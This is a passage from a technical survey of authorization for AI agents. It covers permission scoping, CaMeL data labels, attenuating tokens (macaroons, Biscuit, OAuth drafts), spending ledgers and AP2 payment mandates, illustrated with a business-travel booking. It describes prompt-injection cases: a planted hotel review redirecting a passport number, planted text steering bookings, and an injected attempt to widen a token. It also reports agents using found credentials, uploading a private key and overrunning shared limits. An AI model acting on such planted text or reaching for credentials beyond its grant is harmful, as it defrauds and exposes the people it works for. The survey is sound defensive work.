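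Commercial products made similar mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 operations when its tools needed only 32. The extra permissions let the connector modify and delete emails, although it offered only read features.

The solver can return a larger set of operations than necessary. If it minimizes a plain sum of the operations each scope permits, operations that two scopes share count twice. Suppose two narrow scopes permit three and four operations, with two in common. Together they permit five but count as seven, so the solver would choose a broader scope that permits six. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that MiniScope doesn't address whether the best answer is unique.

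MiniScope increased running time by only 1% to 6%, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure attack success or completed tasks. The agent writes the plan, so if the plan is malicious, even the smallest set of permissions it needs is harmful, and MiniScope relies on the user to notice. A single permission can also be broad, such as Slack's standard messaging permission, which lets an app write to anyone in the workspace.

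For a task as repetitive as business travel, a template written by developers is the best choice. The employee enters the cities and dates in a form, ordinary code fills in the limits, and no model has to interpret the request. MiniScope's method can help choose the narrowest account permissions for the template. Generated policies make more sense for requests nobody can predict, provided the policies stay within upper limits set by a person.

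### CaMeL: labels that follow the data

AGENTCAP checks where a payment's recipient came from. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, applies this kind of check to every value the agent handles. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but they are attached to data and don't grant access to a tool. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A model that sees the user's request, but no untrusted text, writes the plan as a short program.
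2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Values derived from it carry the labels along.
5. Before each tool call, fixed rules check the labels on the arguments.

Suppose the employee asks the agent to email a passport number to the hotel, using the address on the hotel's web page. An attacker has posted a review on that page with a false contact address.

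| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Passport number | The company's traveller profile | The employee and the company |
| Contact address | The hotel's page, untrusted | Anyone |

A tool permission for this task has to allow one email to an address nobody knew in advance. If an untrusted page supplies a plausible address that belongs to an attacker, the agent still calls the right tool at the right time, so the permission check passes and the attacker gets the passport number. CaMeL's rules can block the email because the address came from an untrusted page and the attacker isn't a permitted reader of the passport number.

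The same rules would block the hotel's real address if it came from that page. The employee would have to confirm it, or the company could take it from its own directory. Such refusals are the method's main drawback. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks without attacks, compared with 59 for Progent. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 and rejected at least 17 plans on security grounds, even though there were no attacks.

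Separating the two models isn't enough without the rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that with the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Correct labels also matter. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that the implementation dropped labels when the second model extracted a value, and attacks that corrupted data succeeded 23.1% of the time.

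CaMeL also requires more preparation. Its first model writes code to handle a tool's reply before seeing one, so developers must document the format of each tool's replies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job.

Nikolaou and colleagues added a check that examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for AgentDojo's tools. The other six depend on facts known only during the task, such as who can currently read a shared file. Checking early is particularly useful for purchases. If a rule forbids the last step of booking a trip, the check can reveal this before the company buys a flight that costs €60 to cancel.

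### Keeping credentials away from the model

None of these checks help if the agent can find a credential that bypasses them. The PocketOS agent found such a token in an unrelated file and used it. An agent in the INFUSE tests uploaded a private key to an attacker. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues for removing credentials from the agent's context altogether, because the agent then can't misuse them, however it reasons.

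MiniScope lets an agent work without holding the real credentials. It stores them separately and gives the agent a session token that only MiniScope's permission checker accepts. The agent attaches this token to each call. If the call is within the permissions, the checker adds the real credential and forwards the call to the service. Calls made with a stolen session token still have to pass the checker.

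The real credential should also stay off any disk the agent can read. An agent that can run commands can search configuration files and command history, so the credential store should run under a different account or on another machine. Its error messages and logs should also be checked for credentials, because a credential printed in a tool's reply enters the model's context.

### Harm within the rules and rules that are too tight

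A policy can't stop an agent from making a bad choice among permitted actions. Suppose a hotel plants text on its page that persuades the agent to propose its €449 room instead of an equally good one for €380. The room is within the €450 ceiling, so the enforcement point allows the booking and the company loses €69. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their tests, arguing that an attacker who controls the information could falsify it and that even a person couldn't tell. That is a fair reason not to blame Progent for the loss.

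Tighter rules can reduce such losses. A €400 ceiling would have ruled out the expensive room, and showing the employee several offers would have made the high price easier to notice. For the mistakes that remain, the company depends on free cancellation and the other ways of reversing them.

Rules that are too tight can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. In two CapScope runs, the initial policy left out permission to edit the source code, so the agent could not make the repair. Conseca stopped its agent from creating an empty file before writing a summary, and the agent couldn't find another way to proceed. *Authorization Architectures* therefore recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

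A refusal halfway through a task can be expensive. Suppose the hotel raises its price from €380 to €388 after the agent has bought the flight. A rule that allows exactly €380 blocks the booking, and abandoning the trip now costs €60. The company could avoid this by asking the employee at the start to approve a price of up to €400. If a call still breaks a rule, the enforcement point should return an error that identifies the rule and let a person approve that one call. The company should also log these refusals, because a rule that people override every week is probably wrong.

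## Issuing tokens whose authority can only shrink

A table of permissions is enough when one enforcement point handles every call and can look up what each agent may do. But when a coordinating agent hands the hotel booking to a second agent that works through another company's servers, it has to pass the limits along with the task. The coordinator could pass on its own token, but then the hotel agent could buy flights too. *Attenuation* avoids this by having the coordinator derive a new token from its own, with equal or less authority, and pass that on instead.

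Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced capabilities in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966) as unforgeable tokens of authority. The operating system kept these tokens in memory that ordinary programs could not alter. No operating system controls both a company's agents and a hotel's server, so tokens that pass between them need cryptography to prevent forgery.

### Building a macaroon

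*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presented a token whose authority its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. A macaroon relies on a *keyed hash*, a function written HMAC(key, message) that turns a secret key and a message into a short string. Nobody can compute the string without the key or recover the key from the string.

Suppose a travel-booking service issues a macaroon to the coordinator at 10:00:

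1. The service picks a secret root key *K* and a public identifier, "trip-7", and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "trip-7").
2. It adds a restriction, called a *caveat*, by using *s*₀ as the key for the next hash: *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "amount ≤ €1,000").
3. It adds an expiry time in the same way: *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "time < 10:30").
4. It sends the coordinator the identifier, the two caveats and *s*₂, but not *K*, *s*₀ or *s*₁.

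The coordinator can now add its own caveats. It computes *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "tool = book_hotel") and *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, "amount ≤ €400"), then sends the hotel agent the identifier, all four caveats and *s*₄. When the hotel agent makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from *K* and the listed caveats. If the result equals *s*₄, the service checks the request against every caveat.

To delete the €400 caveat, the hotel agent would have to present *s*₃ as the final hash, but it never received *s*₃ and cannot work it out from *s*₄. If it changes €400 to €900, the hash the service computes no longer matches the one in the token. It can add "amount ≤ €1,000" at the end, but the service enforces every caveat, so the limit stays at €400. The coordinator still has *s*₂ and all its original authority, so the new caveats bind only the hotel agent.

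A caveat can also require a fresh statement from another service, such as a manager's approval. Birgisson and colleagues call this a third-party caveat and consider it their main innovation. The coordinator picks a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the approval service and one for the booking service. If the manager agrees, the approval service uses its copy to build a second macaroon, which might be valid for two minutes. The booking service verifies that macaroon with the other copy, so the two services never need to communicate directly. The agent must tie the approval to its own macaroon by hashing the two signatures together. Otherwise, a dishonest service that received the approval could reuse it elsewhere.

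The main weakness of macaroons is that verifying one requires the secret key *K*, and anyone who knows *K* can also write a new macaroon with any caveats. If the airline, the hotel and the rental firm all held the same key, the hotel could forge a macaroon for a €1,000 flight. A company with a single enforcement point in front of its tools avoids this, because the same program can issue and verify the macaroons. Madden (2024) also notes that macaroons have no formal standard and that the library most implementations follow is quirky.

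### Public keys instead of a shared secret

Biscuit, a token format from the Eclipse Foundation, uses public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token with its private key, and anyone with the issuer's public key can verify it. The block also contains a new public key, and the holder receives the matching private key for signing the next block. Each holder passes on only the newest private key, so the recipient can add blocks but cannot remove any.

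The restrictions in a Biscuit are rules in Datalog, a logic language. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) gives examples such as checking that a budget is at most 50 cents or that the delegating agent belongs to a trusted domain. Datalog can express more than a simple limit, but every verifier needs a logic engine, and an attacker could write rules that take a very long time to evaluate. Prakash therefore caps evaluation at 1,000 iterations and recommends four fixed templates as the default.

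A third approach is a chain of JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are small signed documents that many web services already use. The issuer signs the first token, each holder signs the next, and the last agent presents the whole chain. Each token restates its authority in full, so an auditor can read the last one by itself. But the verifier has to compare every token with its parent, and a bug in that comparison could let authority grow. Macaroons and Biscuits don't need this comparison because an added condition can only narrow what a token allows.

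The table's Biscuit sizes come from Prakash's tests, and its JWT sizes come from *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026).

| | Macaroon | Biscuit | Chain of JWTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can verify it | Services that know the root key | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| Who can forge wider authority | Anyone who knows the root key, including every verifier | Only someone with the issuer's private key | Only someone with the issuer's private key |
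| Size | The identifier, the caveats and one short hash | About 0.5 KB, plus 340–380 bytes per delegation | 1–4 KB per token |
| Revocation before expiry | The service deletes the root key | Verifiers check a list of revoked tokens | Verifiers check a list of revoked tokens |

Speed used to be a strong argument for macaroons, but it is no longer a good reason for several companies to share a secret. In tests by Birgisson and colleagues, a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds, while a signature with RSA, an older public-key method, took 458 microseconds. Generating a new RSA key pair, which each delegation would require, took 54,000 microseconds. Prakash, using a very different computer and a newer signature method, Ed25519, verified a token with five delegations in under 750 microseconds.

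### What OAuth already provides

In OAuth, an *authorization server* issues every token. A token's scope covers a whole set of operations, but an extension called *rich authorization requests* lets an app ask for more specific permission, such as to book one hotel stay on 10–12 June for at most €400. Neither scopes nor rich authorization requests let the holder derive a narrower token.

*Token exchange*, another extension, lets an agent send its token to the authorization server and ask for a narrower one to give to another agent. The agent has to contact the server each time because services accept only tokens the server has signed, and changing a signed token invalidates the signature. The new token can list the agents that handled the task earlier, but the list doesn't prove that authority narrowed at each step. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) explains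 that services treat the list as history for auditors.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, covers transaction tokens for agents. It also relies on a central service, which replaces the token each time work passes to another agent.

Central control lets the server see every delegation and refuse new ones as soon as the company suspects an attack. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, argue that an online check is usually worth the delay because network access is common. In Prakash's test, model calls took an average of 1.0 to 1.7 seconds each, so one more request to a nearby server would add little to the total time.

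Token exchange is probably the best choice for a company that runs all its own agents. Deriving tokens offline is more useful when the companies involved don't all share one server, or when agents have to keep working while the server is down.

### The six invariants of the Attenuating Authorization Tokens draft

Niyikiza's draft adds offline attenuation to OAuth. The authorization server signs only the first token, called the root. Every token names its holder's public key, and the holder uses the matching private key to derive further tokens and to sign calls. An enforcement point can check an entire chain of tokens with only the root issuer's public key, and it must reject any chain that breaks one of six invariants.

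| Invariant | Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| I1, delegation authority | The key named in the parent token must sign the child | A stranger deriving a token from a copy |
| I2, depth | The depth rises by exactly one at each step, and no child can raise the maximum | Endless delegation |
| I3, lifetime | The child expires no later than its parent | Authority outlasting the original grant |
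| I4, capability | The child has no tools its parent lacks, and its limits are at least as strict | Authority growing along the chain |
| I5, cryptographic linkage | The child contains a hash of its parent's signed content | Someone attaching the child to a different parent |
| I6, proof of possession | The holder of the last token signs each call | Someone using a stolen token |

If *C*(*T*) is the set of calls that token *T* allows, the fourth invariant requires

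*C*(child) ⊆ *C*(parent)

which is the same test that Progent applies to a new policy.

Asor's rival draft shows why the first invariant matters. Its verification steps require a valid signature on every token but do not specify which key must sign a child token. Read literally, the draft would let anyone with a copy of a parent token sign a child token for themselves. Developers who follow Asor's draft should add Niyikiza's rule.

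The fifth invariant matters when one agent holds several tokens. Suppose the coordinator has root tokens for trips to Madrid and Vienna, and both allow the same hotel bookings. Without the hash, the hotel agent could present its Madrid token as a child of the Vienna root. The other checks could all pass, and the company would record the booking under the wrong trip.

The capability invariant is the hardest to implement. The draft defines nine types of limit on a tool's arguments, including exact values, ranges, and lists of permitted or excluded values. Once a token limits any argument of a tool, the enforcement point refuses calls that omit a listed argument or include an unlisted one. A child token must therefore list exactly the same arguments as its parent. In practice, the root token has to name every argument, with a wildcard for those that may take any value.

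The comparison also rejects some safe changes. If the root allows every hotel except two, the coordinator cannot narrow this to one named hotel, because the draft doesn't accept an exact value as the child of an exclusion list. The company can avoid this by putting the exclusion inside an "all" limit, which combines several conditions. A child can then keep the exclusion and add the name of the hotel.

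*Proof of possession* is a signature showing that whoever presents a token holds the key it was issued to. For each call, the agent's runtime signs a statement containing the tool, the exact arguments, the time and a unique identifier. The recommended window for accepting a statement is 30 seconds either side of the enforcement point's clock, so an attacker who intercepts one could repeat the call for up to about a minute. The draft therefore requires enforcement points to record each identifier and refuse repeats for payments, bookings and other calls with side effects. If two enforcement points accept the same token, they have to either share that record or require each statement to name the enforcement point it is meant for. Sharing the record requires a network connection, so the system is then not fully "offline".

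Macaroons can require proof of possession, although Niyikiza presents it as an advantage over them. Birgisson and colleagues describe a caveat that requires a signature from a particular key. Both versions stop someone who has stolen only the token, but they don't stop prompt injection, because the runtime may sign any call the model requests. Like any other credential, the private key should be kept where the model can't access it, for example in the separate wallet program that Subramanian and Sengupta propose, which signs on the agent's behalf.

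### A hotel token and an attempt to widen it

Suppose that at 10:00 the company's authorization server gives the coordinator a root token that is valid for 30 minutes and covers travel bookings of up to €1,000. At 10:12, after the employee has approved the €380 room, the coordinator derives a token for the hotel agent. This token lasts five minutes and covers hotel bookings of up to €400, which leaves room for a small price rise. An instruction planted on the hotel's page then leads the hotel agent to derive another token for itself, with the limit back at €1,000.

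| | Root token | Hotel token | Attempted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Authorization server | Coordinator | Hotel agent |
| Held by | Coordinator | Hotel agent | Hotel agent, under a new key |
| Tools | Flight, hotel and car booking | Hotel booking | Hotel booking |
| Amount per call | Up to €1,000 | Up to €400 | Up to €1,000 |
| Valid | 10:00–10:30 | 10:12–10:17 | 10:13–10:17 |
| Depth | 0, maximum 2 | 1, maximum 2 | 2, maximum 2 |

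The hotel agent presents all three tokens with its call. The enforcement point confirms that the right key signed each token, that the depth rises by one each time and stays within the maximum, and that no token outlasts its parent. It then compares the limits on the amount and refuses the call because €1,000 is more than €400, which violates the capability invariant, I4. The root token's limit of €1,000 makes no difference, because the enforcement point compares each token with its immediate parent.

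The coordinator could have prevented the attempt from getting that far by setting the hotel token's maximum depth to 1, since the hotel agent had no reason to delegate. Other ways of gaining authority fail at different checks:

| Attempt | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Change €400 to €1,000 inside the hotel token | The coordinator's signature |
| Sign a €1,000 token as a direct child of the root | Delegation authority (I1) |
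| Derive a token that lasts until 10:30 | Lifetime (I3) |
| Add flight booking to a derived token | Capability (I4) |
| Present the hotel token with another trip's root | Cryptographic linkage (I5) |
| Present a copy of the root token alone | Proof of possession (I6) |
| Use the valid hotel token to request a €450 room | The limit on the call's arguments |

A second €380 booking at 10:14 would pass every check. The token limits the amount of each call but not the number of calls or the total spent, so the company also needs to keep a running total.

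The €400 limit works only if the hotel tool keeps to it. The enforcement point checks the amount the agent sends, but the draft relies on the tool to act on that amount correctly. If the tool charged whatever the room cost, the company could receive a bill for €900 even if the agent sent €400. The tool should treat the amount as the most it may charge. The currency should be a separate argument with its own limit.

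Short-lived tokens can also expire before a retry. If the hotel's reply gets lost and the runtime retries at 10:18, the hotel token will have expired. The coordinator can derive a new one without contacting the authorization server, and the runtime can then resend the stored call with its original idempotency key.

Subramanian and Sengupta describe a similar arrangement for booking a holiday. The coordinator has a $5,000 budget and gives a flight agent a token with a $1,500 limit that lets it search for and hold seats but not buy them. After the user approves the whole plan, the coordinator revokes the holding tokens and issues new ones for the bookings. This is a good pattern because the agents have no authority to spend money while they read offers from strangers. The arrangement is only a proposal, without performance or security tests, and it leaves each service to decide whether one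 token is narrower than another.

### Limits and status of the draft

Niyikiza states what the tokens cannot do. They offer no protection if the authorization server issues overly broad root tokens or an enforcement point skips its checks. An agent can still make harmful calls within its limits, in any order and any number of times. Someone who steals a holder's private key can use that holder's authority until the token expires. The draft has no way to revoke an individual token and no rules for human approval.

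Asor adds that deriving a narrow token leaves the broader parent valid. In the hotel case, the hotel agent receives a copy of the root token but cannot sign calls with it without the coordinator's key, so this is safe as long as that key stays secret. If an attacker compromises the coordinator, the narrow hotel token offers no protection.

Each token is 1 to 4 KB, so a chain of two or more can exceed the 4 to 8 KB that many web servers accept in a request's header. Niyikiza therefore recommends sending the chain in the request body. The capability rules are new, and their formal verification is still in progress. An automated search found no counterexamples with up to eight limits and eight values, which is encouraging but does not prove that the rules are correct.

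The document is an individual Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit one, and publication doesn't mean the IETF endorses it. Niyikiza published the first version on 16 March 2026 and the second, numbered 01, on 15 June. Version 01, which expires on 17 December 2026, was still the latest in October, and the IETF's status page showed no adoption by a working group. Niyikiza has asked the IETF's OAuth working group whether the problem is within its scope. Niyikiza works for Tenuo, which provides the reference implementation.

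Several other drafts address the same problem. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) would add a verifiable record of each delegation to ordinary OAuth tokens. Asor's draft, from September 2026, uses the same names as Niyikiza's for the depth and parent-hash fields, and Asor hopes the two drafts will converge. Asor's draft also lets verifiers cache a list of revoked tokens and lets a child token limit something its parent left open, so wildcards aren't needed.

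Because the standards are still unsettled, a company that wants offline attenuation now should keep the token format in one replaceable library. The field names are likely to change sooner than the checks.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses a single JWT, called a compact token, when an agent calls a tool directly, and a Biscuit, called a chained token, when work passes through several agents. AIP also identifies agents by a web address or a public key, and sets rules for carrying tokens over MCP, ordinary web requests and A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. Each delegation must include a reason, and the last agent can add a signed report of the result and its cost. That report is only the agent's own account unless someone else checks and countersigns it.

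Prakash tested versions in the programming languages Python and Rust on a single laptop:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Compact token | 356 bytes; 0.05 ms to verify in Rust, 0.19 ms in Python |
| Chained token, no delegations | 444–520 bytes; 0.11–0.19 ms to verify |
| Chained token, five delegations | 2,196–2,448 bytes; 0.45–0.75 ms to verify |
| MCP call over a local connection | 0.18–0.22 ms added to a 0.30 ms call |
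| Two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms, or 0.086% |

These figures are good evidence that checking signatures will not slow agents down noticeably. They probably understate the delay the first time a verifier handles a company's key, because the verifier has to fetch the public key from that company's website. Verification is purely local, as Prakash describes it, only when the verifier already has the key or the key is part of the agent's identifier.

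The security test repeated six attacks 100 times each, so its 600 attempts are less informative than 600 different attacks would be. AIP rejected all six attacks, while plain JWTs stopped four. Plain JWTs let through an attack that exceeded the maximum delegation depth and one that left the reason for a delegation blank, because they have no rule about either. AIP requires a reason, but an agent could satisfy that rule with any text.

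AIP has gaps that matter for an agent that spends money. Unlike Niyikiza's design, it does not by itself stop an attacker from replaying a stolen token before it expires, so Prakash relies on short lifetimes and secure connections. The verifier rejects a delegation that raises the budget, but it does not track spending. AIP has an error code for an exceeded budget, but for the call itself Prakash describes only a check that the declared budget isn't negative. Before relying on AIP, a company should test whether a €450 booking fails under a €400 token.

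The protection against a hijacked website also looks weak. Prakash argues that a forged identity document would fail its signature check. But the public key is in the same document, so an attacker could apparently replace it with their own and re-sign the document. The check helps only if the verifier already knows the original key.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication. A token can't limit what an agent does on a server that doesn't check credentials. Until that changes, a company can put its own enforcement point in front of such servers, as long as it also blocks the agent from connecting to them directly.

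## Capping what an agent can spend

A limit on each payment leaves the total uncapped. An agent that may pay up to €200 per call and makes five calls a second can spend €600,000 in ten minutes through 3,000 payments that are each within the limit. Also limiting the number of calls, with a limit like AGENTCAP's, caps the total as long as one counter covers every payment. For example, an agent limited to five payments of up to €200 can spend at most €1,000.

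The same problem arises when several agents share the work. For example, the coordinator could give each of three sub-agents a token with a €1,000 limit. Attenuation allows this because no token's limit exceeds its parent's. If each sub-agent has its own counter, they can spend €3,000 in total.

Telling agents about a shared limit is not enough to make them keep to it. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of three agents a task and a shared limit of 20 command runs. Teams told only the limit exceeded it in all five trials, and teams that could also see the running total exceeded it in four out of five. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st run, no team exceeded the limit, and average progress on the task did not fall. The sample is small and the limit was on command runs rather than money, but a company shouldn't expect agents to keep to a spending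 limit more reliably.

### Reserving money in a central ledger

The most direct remedy is a ledger with one balance for the whole trip. The enforcement point reserves money from it before each payment:

1. An agent requests a €380 hotel room.
2. In a single database transaction, the ledger checks that €380 is available and reserves it. If these were separate steps, two agents could both find the same €380 available.
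3. The enforcement point sends the payment with its idempotency key.
4. If the hotel confirms, the ledger marks the money as spent. If the hotel clearly refuses, the ledger releases it.

The difficult case is a payment that gets no reply. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a refund after a timeout can cause agents to exceed a budget. In the version below, agents A and B each have €400 of an €800 budget.

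| Event | Ledger that refunds after a timeout | Ledger that keeps the reservation |
|---|---|---|
| B pays €400 | €400 left | €400 left |
| A sends a €400 payment and the reply gets lost | €0 left | €0 left |
| A's request times out | €400 left | €0 left |
| B asks to pay another €400 | Approved | Refused |
| A's original payment goes through | €1,200 spent | €800 spent |

Zhu and Wang's ledger therefore puts every unit of the budget in one of six states:

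available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money in transit is moving between agents. Money is quarantined when the gateway may have sent a payment but the outcome is unknown. It becomes available again only if the payment service proves that the payment did not happen, however long that takes. If nobody can determine the outcome, the ledger records the money as forfeited.

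Zhu and Wang tested the design with model-checking software and by deliberately crashing two database processes. The tests caught an error in a version that refunded after a timeout. They did not connect the design to a real payment service. The guarantee holds only if every payment goes through the gateway and no charge exceeds the maximum the ledger reserved.

A central ledger adds a request to every payment, and no agent can pay while the ledger is down. Unresolved payments can also tie up money needed for the trip. These are minor drawbacks for a company with a few agents, so a central ledger should be the default. It should return refunds to the balance only when the money arrives, and count cancellation fees as spent.

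### Dividing the budget in advance

The coordinator can instead give each agent its own share, such as €450 for the flight, €400 for the hotel and €150 for the car. The agents can then pay without contacting each other, but one can run short while another has money left. If the flight costs €400 and the only suitable hotel costs €420, the whole trip comes to €970, but the hotel agent can't pay for the room. Someone has to move €20 from the flight share to the hotel share, so the agents have to be in contact again.

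Splitting a budget is safe only if the coordinator can no longer spend the part it gives away. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, describes a budget object in the programming language Rust that enforces this. Spending from the object uses it up and returns a new one with the remainder. Code that spends the old object again won't compile. This protects a budget within one program but not across several companies' servers.

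A budget split can also fail if the software doesn't check its inputs. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, subtracts a child agent's allowance from its parent's budget, but an early version accepted negative amounts. A coordinator with €1,000 could have given a child −€500 and ended up with €1,500. The next version fixed this. An auditor should test any budget system with a negative allowance.

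*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, reserves each sub-agent's limit from its parent's remaining budget and also debits the parent for every payment. The sub-agents' spending therefore can't exceed the top-level limit.

### Why offline checks can't enforce a shared total

Suppose the airline and the hotel both accept a €1,000 token and verify it without contacting anyone. An agent spends €600 at the hotel, then presents the token to the airline for a €600 flight. The hotel payment doesn't change the token or its signature, so the airline must give the same answer whether or not the agent has already paid the hotel. Accepting the token lets the agent spend €1,200 in total, but refusing it means also refusing an agent that has spent nothing.

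No better signature or stricter caveat changes this, because the missing fact is what happened at the hotel. Zhu and Wang prove a general version of the argument, and Heng reaches the same conclusion for separate checks on any shared limit. If *n* verifiers work offline with limits *b*₁ to *bₙ*, they can guarantee a total budget *B* only when

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *bₙ* ≤ *B*

which means dividing the budget in advance. Each verifier also has to remember what it has already accepted, or an agent could present the same €400 token to the hotel twice. AIP leaves total spending to the runtime, as Prakash acknowledges.

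### Single-use payment credentials

A third remedy is to give the agent a new payment credential for each purchase, such as a virtual card that works once, at one hotel, for up to €380. The agent then can't use the card to pay someone else, even if it follows a planted instruction, and a thief can't reuse the card after the hotel has charged it.

Single-use credentials cap total spending only if the program that issues them keeps a running total. Otherwise the agent can ask for another one after every purchase. After a timeout, the issuer shouldn't replace a credential until it has revoked the old one or confirmed that nobody charged it. The main drawback is that a single-use card can block legitimate charges. For example, a hotel may charge for the room when the agent books it and for a city tax when the employee arrives.

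### The Agent Payments Protocol

So far, the company has enforced the limits itself. A *mandate*, a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay, lets the merchant or payment provider check them too. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for mandates, in September 2025. According to AP2's documentation, work on standardizing it will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

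AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company can play several of them.

| Role | On the business trip | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The travel agent | Finds the hotel, assembles the order and presents the mandates |
| Trusted surface | The company's approval screen | Shows the terms to the employee and obtains consent; it can't use a language model |
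| Credential provider | The company's card wallet | Checks the payment mandate before releasing a payment credential |
| Merchant | The hotel | Signs the offer and checks the checkout mandate |
| Merchant payment processor | The hotel's payment company | Checks that the credential is for this purchase |

The *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The *payment mandate* covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed offer, so a thief can't use the payment mandate for a different order. Because the mandates are separate, the card network doesn't have to see which room the employee booked.

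Each mandate can be open or closed. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes an open mandate as a set of constraints and the public key of the agent that may use it. A closed mandate applies to one particular transaction.

When the employee is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The hotel sends the agent a signed offer for the €380 room.
2. The approval screen shows the offer to the employee, who approves both closed mandates.
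3. The agent presents the payment mandate to the credential provider and receives a payment credential.
4. The agent gives the hotel the credential and the checkout mandate. The hotel checks them and takes the payment.
5. The hotel and its processor return signed receipts.

When the employee is absent, the approval comes earlier:

1. The agent drafts constraints, such as a room at an approved hotel for up to €400.
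2. The employee approves them on the trusted surface, which produces open mandates. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish.
3. The agent finds a room and gets the hotel's signed offer.
4. The agent signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones.
5. The hotel and the credential provider check every constraint that applies to them. They must reject any constraint they don't recognize.

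### Who enforces the ban on reusing a mandate

An agent with an open mandate for one €400 room could sign closed mandates for rooms at five hotels, and each would satisfy the constraints. AP2 forbids this. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first.

This rule binds the agent, the party the company has least reason to trust. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and classes every agent as a potential attacker. Yet it tells the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model, to avoid signing overlapping mandates. This may be a drafting error, since ordinary code around the model would be a much better place for the rule. Credential providers, networks and processors *may* reject overlapping mandates, but they are not required to.

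AP2's claim that constraints strictly limit the worst-case loss is therefore too strong. For a mandate meant for one purchase, the constraints limit each payment, but the total loss depends on how many times verifiers accept the mandate.

The rules are stricter for mandates that explicitly allow several payments. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a budget constraint whose verifier must add the new amount to all earlier ones and reject a payment that would exceed the limit. A recurrence constraint also limits the number of payments. The oddity is that verifiers have to count the uses of a reusable mandate but not those of a single-use one. A company can take advantage of this by including both constraints in every open payment mandate:

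| Constraint | Setting for the trip | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed payees | Approved travel suppliers | The recipients |
| Amount range | Up to €450 | Each payment |
| Budget | €1,000 | All payments together |
| Agent recurrence | On demand, three times | The number of payments |
| Allowed payment instruments | One company card | The card |
| Execution date | The day of booking | The date of payment, not of the hotel stay |

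The setting for one card matters because a single party has to see every payment to keep the total. The card's credential provider sees them all, while the hotel's processor doesn't see what the airline charged. With two cards from different providers, each provider could keep its own count and allow the full €1,000.

The company should test these limits before relying on them. AP2 doesn't make clear whether a maximum of three occurrences includes the current payment, so a verifier might allow four payments. Its units are also inconsistent. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, but its example contains 100.50, and the example budget is 1000.00 with no stated unit. If a company writes 100000 to mean €1,000 in cents, a verifier that reads the number as euros would allow €100,000.

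FARIGATE, a product that checks AP2 mandates, enforces constraints on payees, amount ranges and payment dates. It records budget and recurrence constraints as evidence, but its documentation lists enforcing them as future work. AP2 has an error code for constraints that a verifier can't check, and returning it would be safer than letting the payment through.

Enforcing single use would add little delay. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier for an earlier version of AP2. The verifier records a unique number from each mandate and rejects any mandate whose number is already recorded. It also checks for the correct task, agent and merchant. In simulations, it stopped every replay and redirection attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. The comparison system had neither check, so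 it was bound to stop none of the attacks.

A verifier that rejects every repeat would also reject a legitimate retry after a lost reply, so it should allow retries with a matching idempotency key.

### Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and x402

Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have their own controls for payments by agents. x402 is an open protocol in which a server responds to a request with a price and the web status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin. The x402 column describes the protocol's basic scheme, in which the agent pays an exact amount.

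| | Visa Intelligent Commerce | Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Stripe shared payment token | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | A threshold above which Visa declines | A range per payment, and a budget | A maximum for all charges on the token | The exact amount |
| Merchant | Optional preferred merchant | List of allowed payees | One seller | One recipient address |
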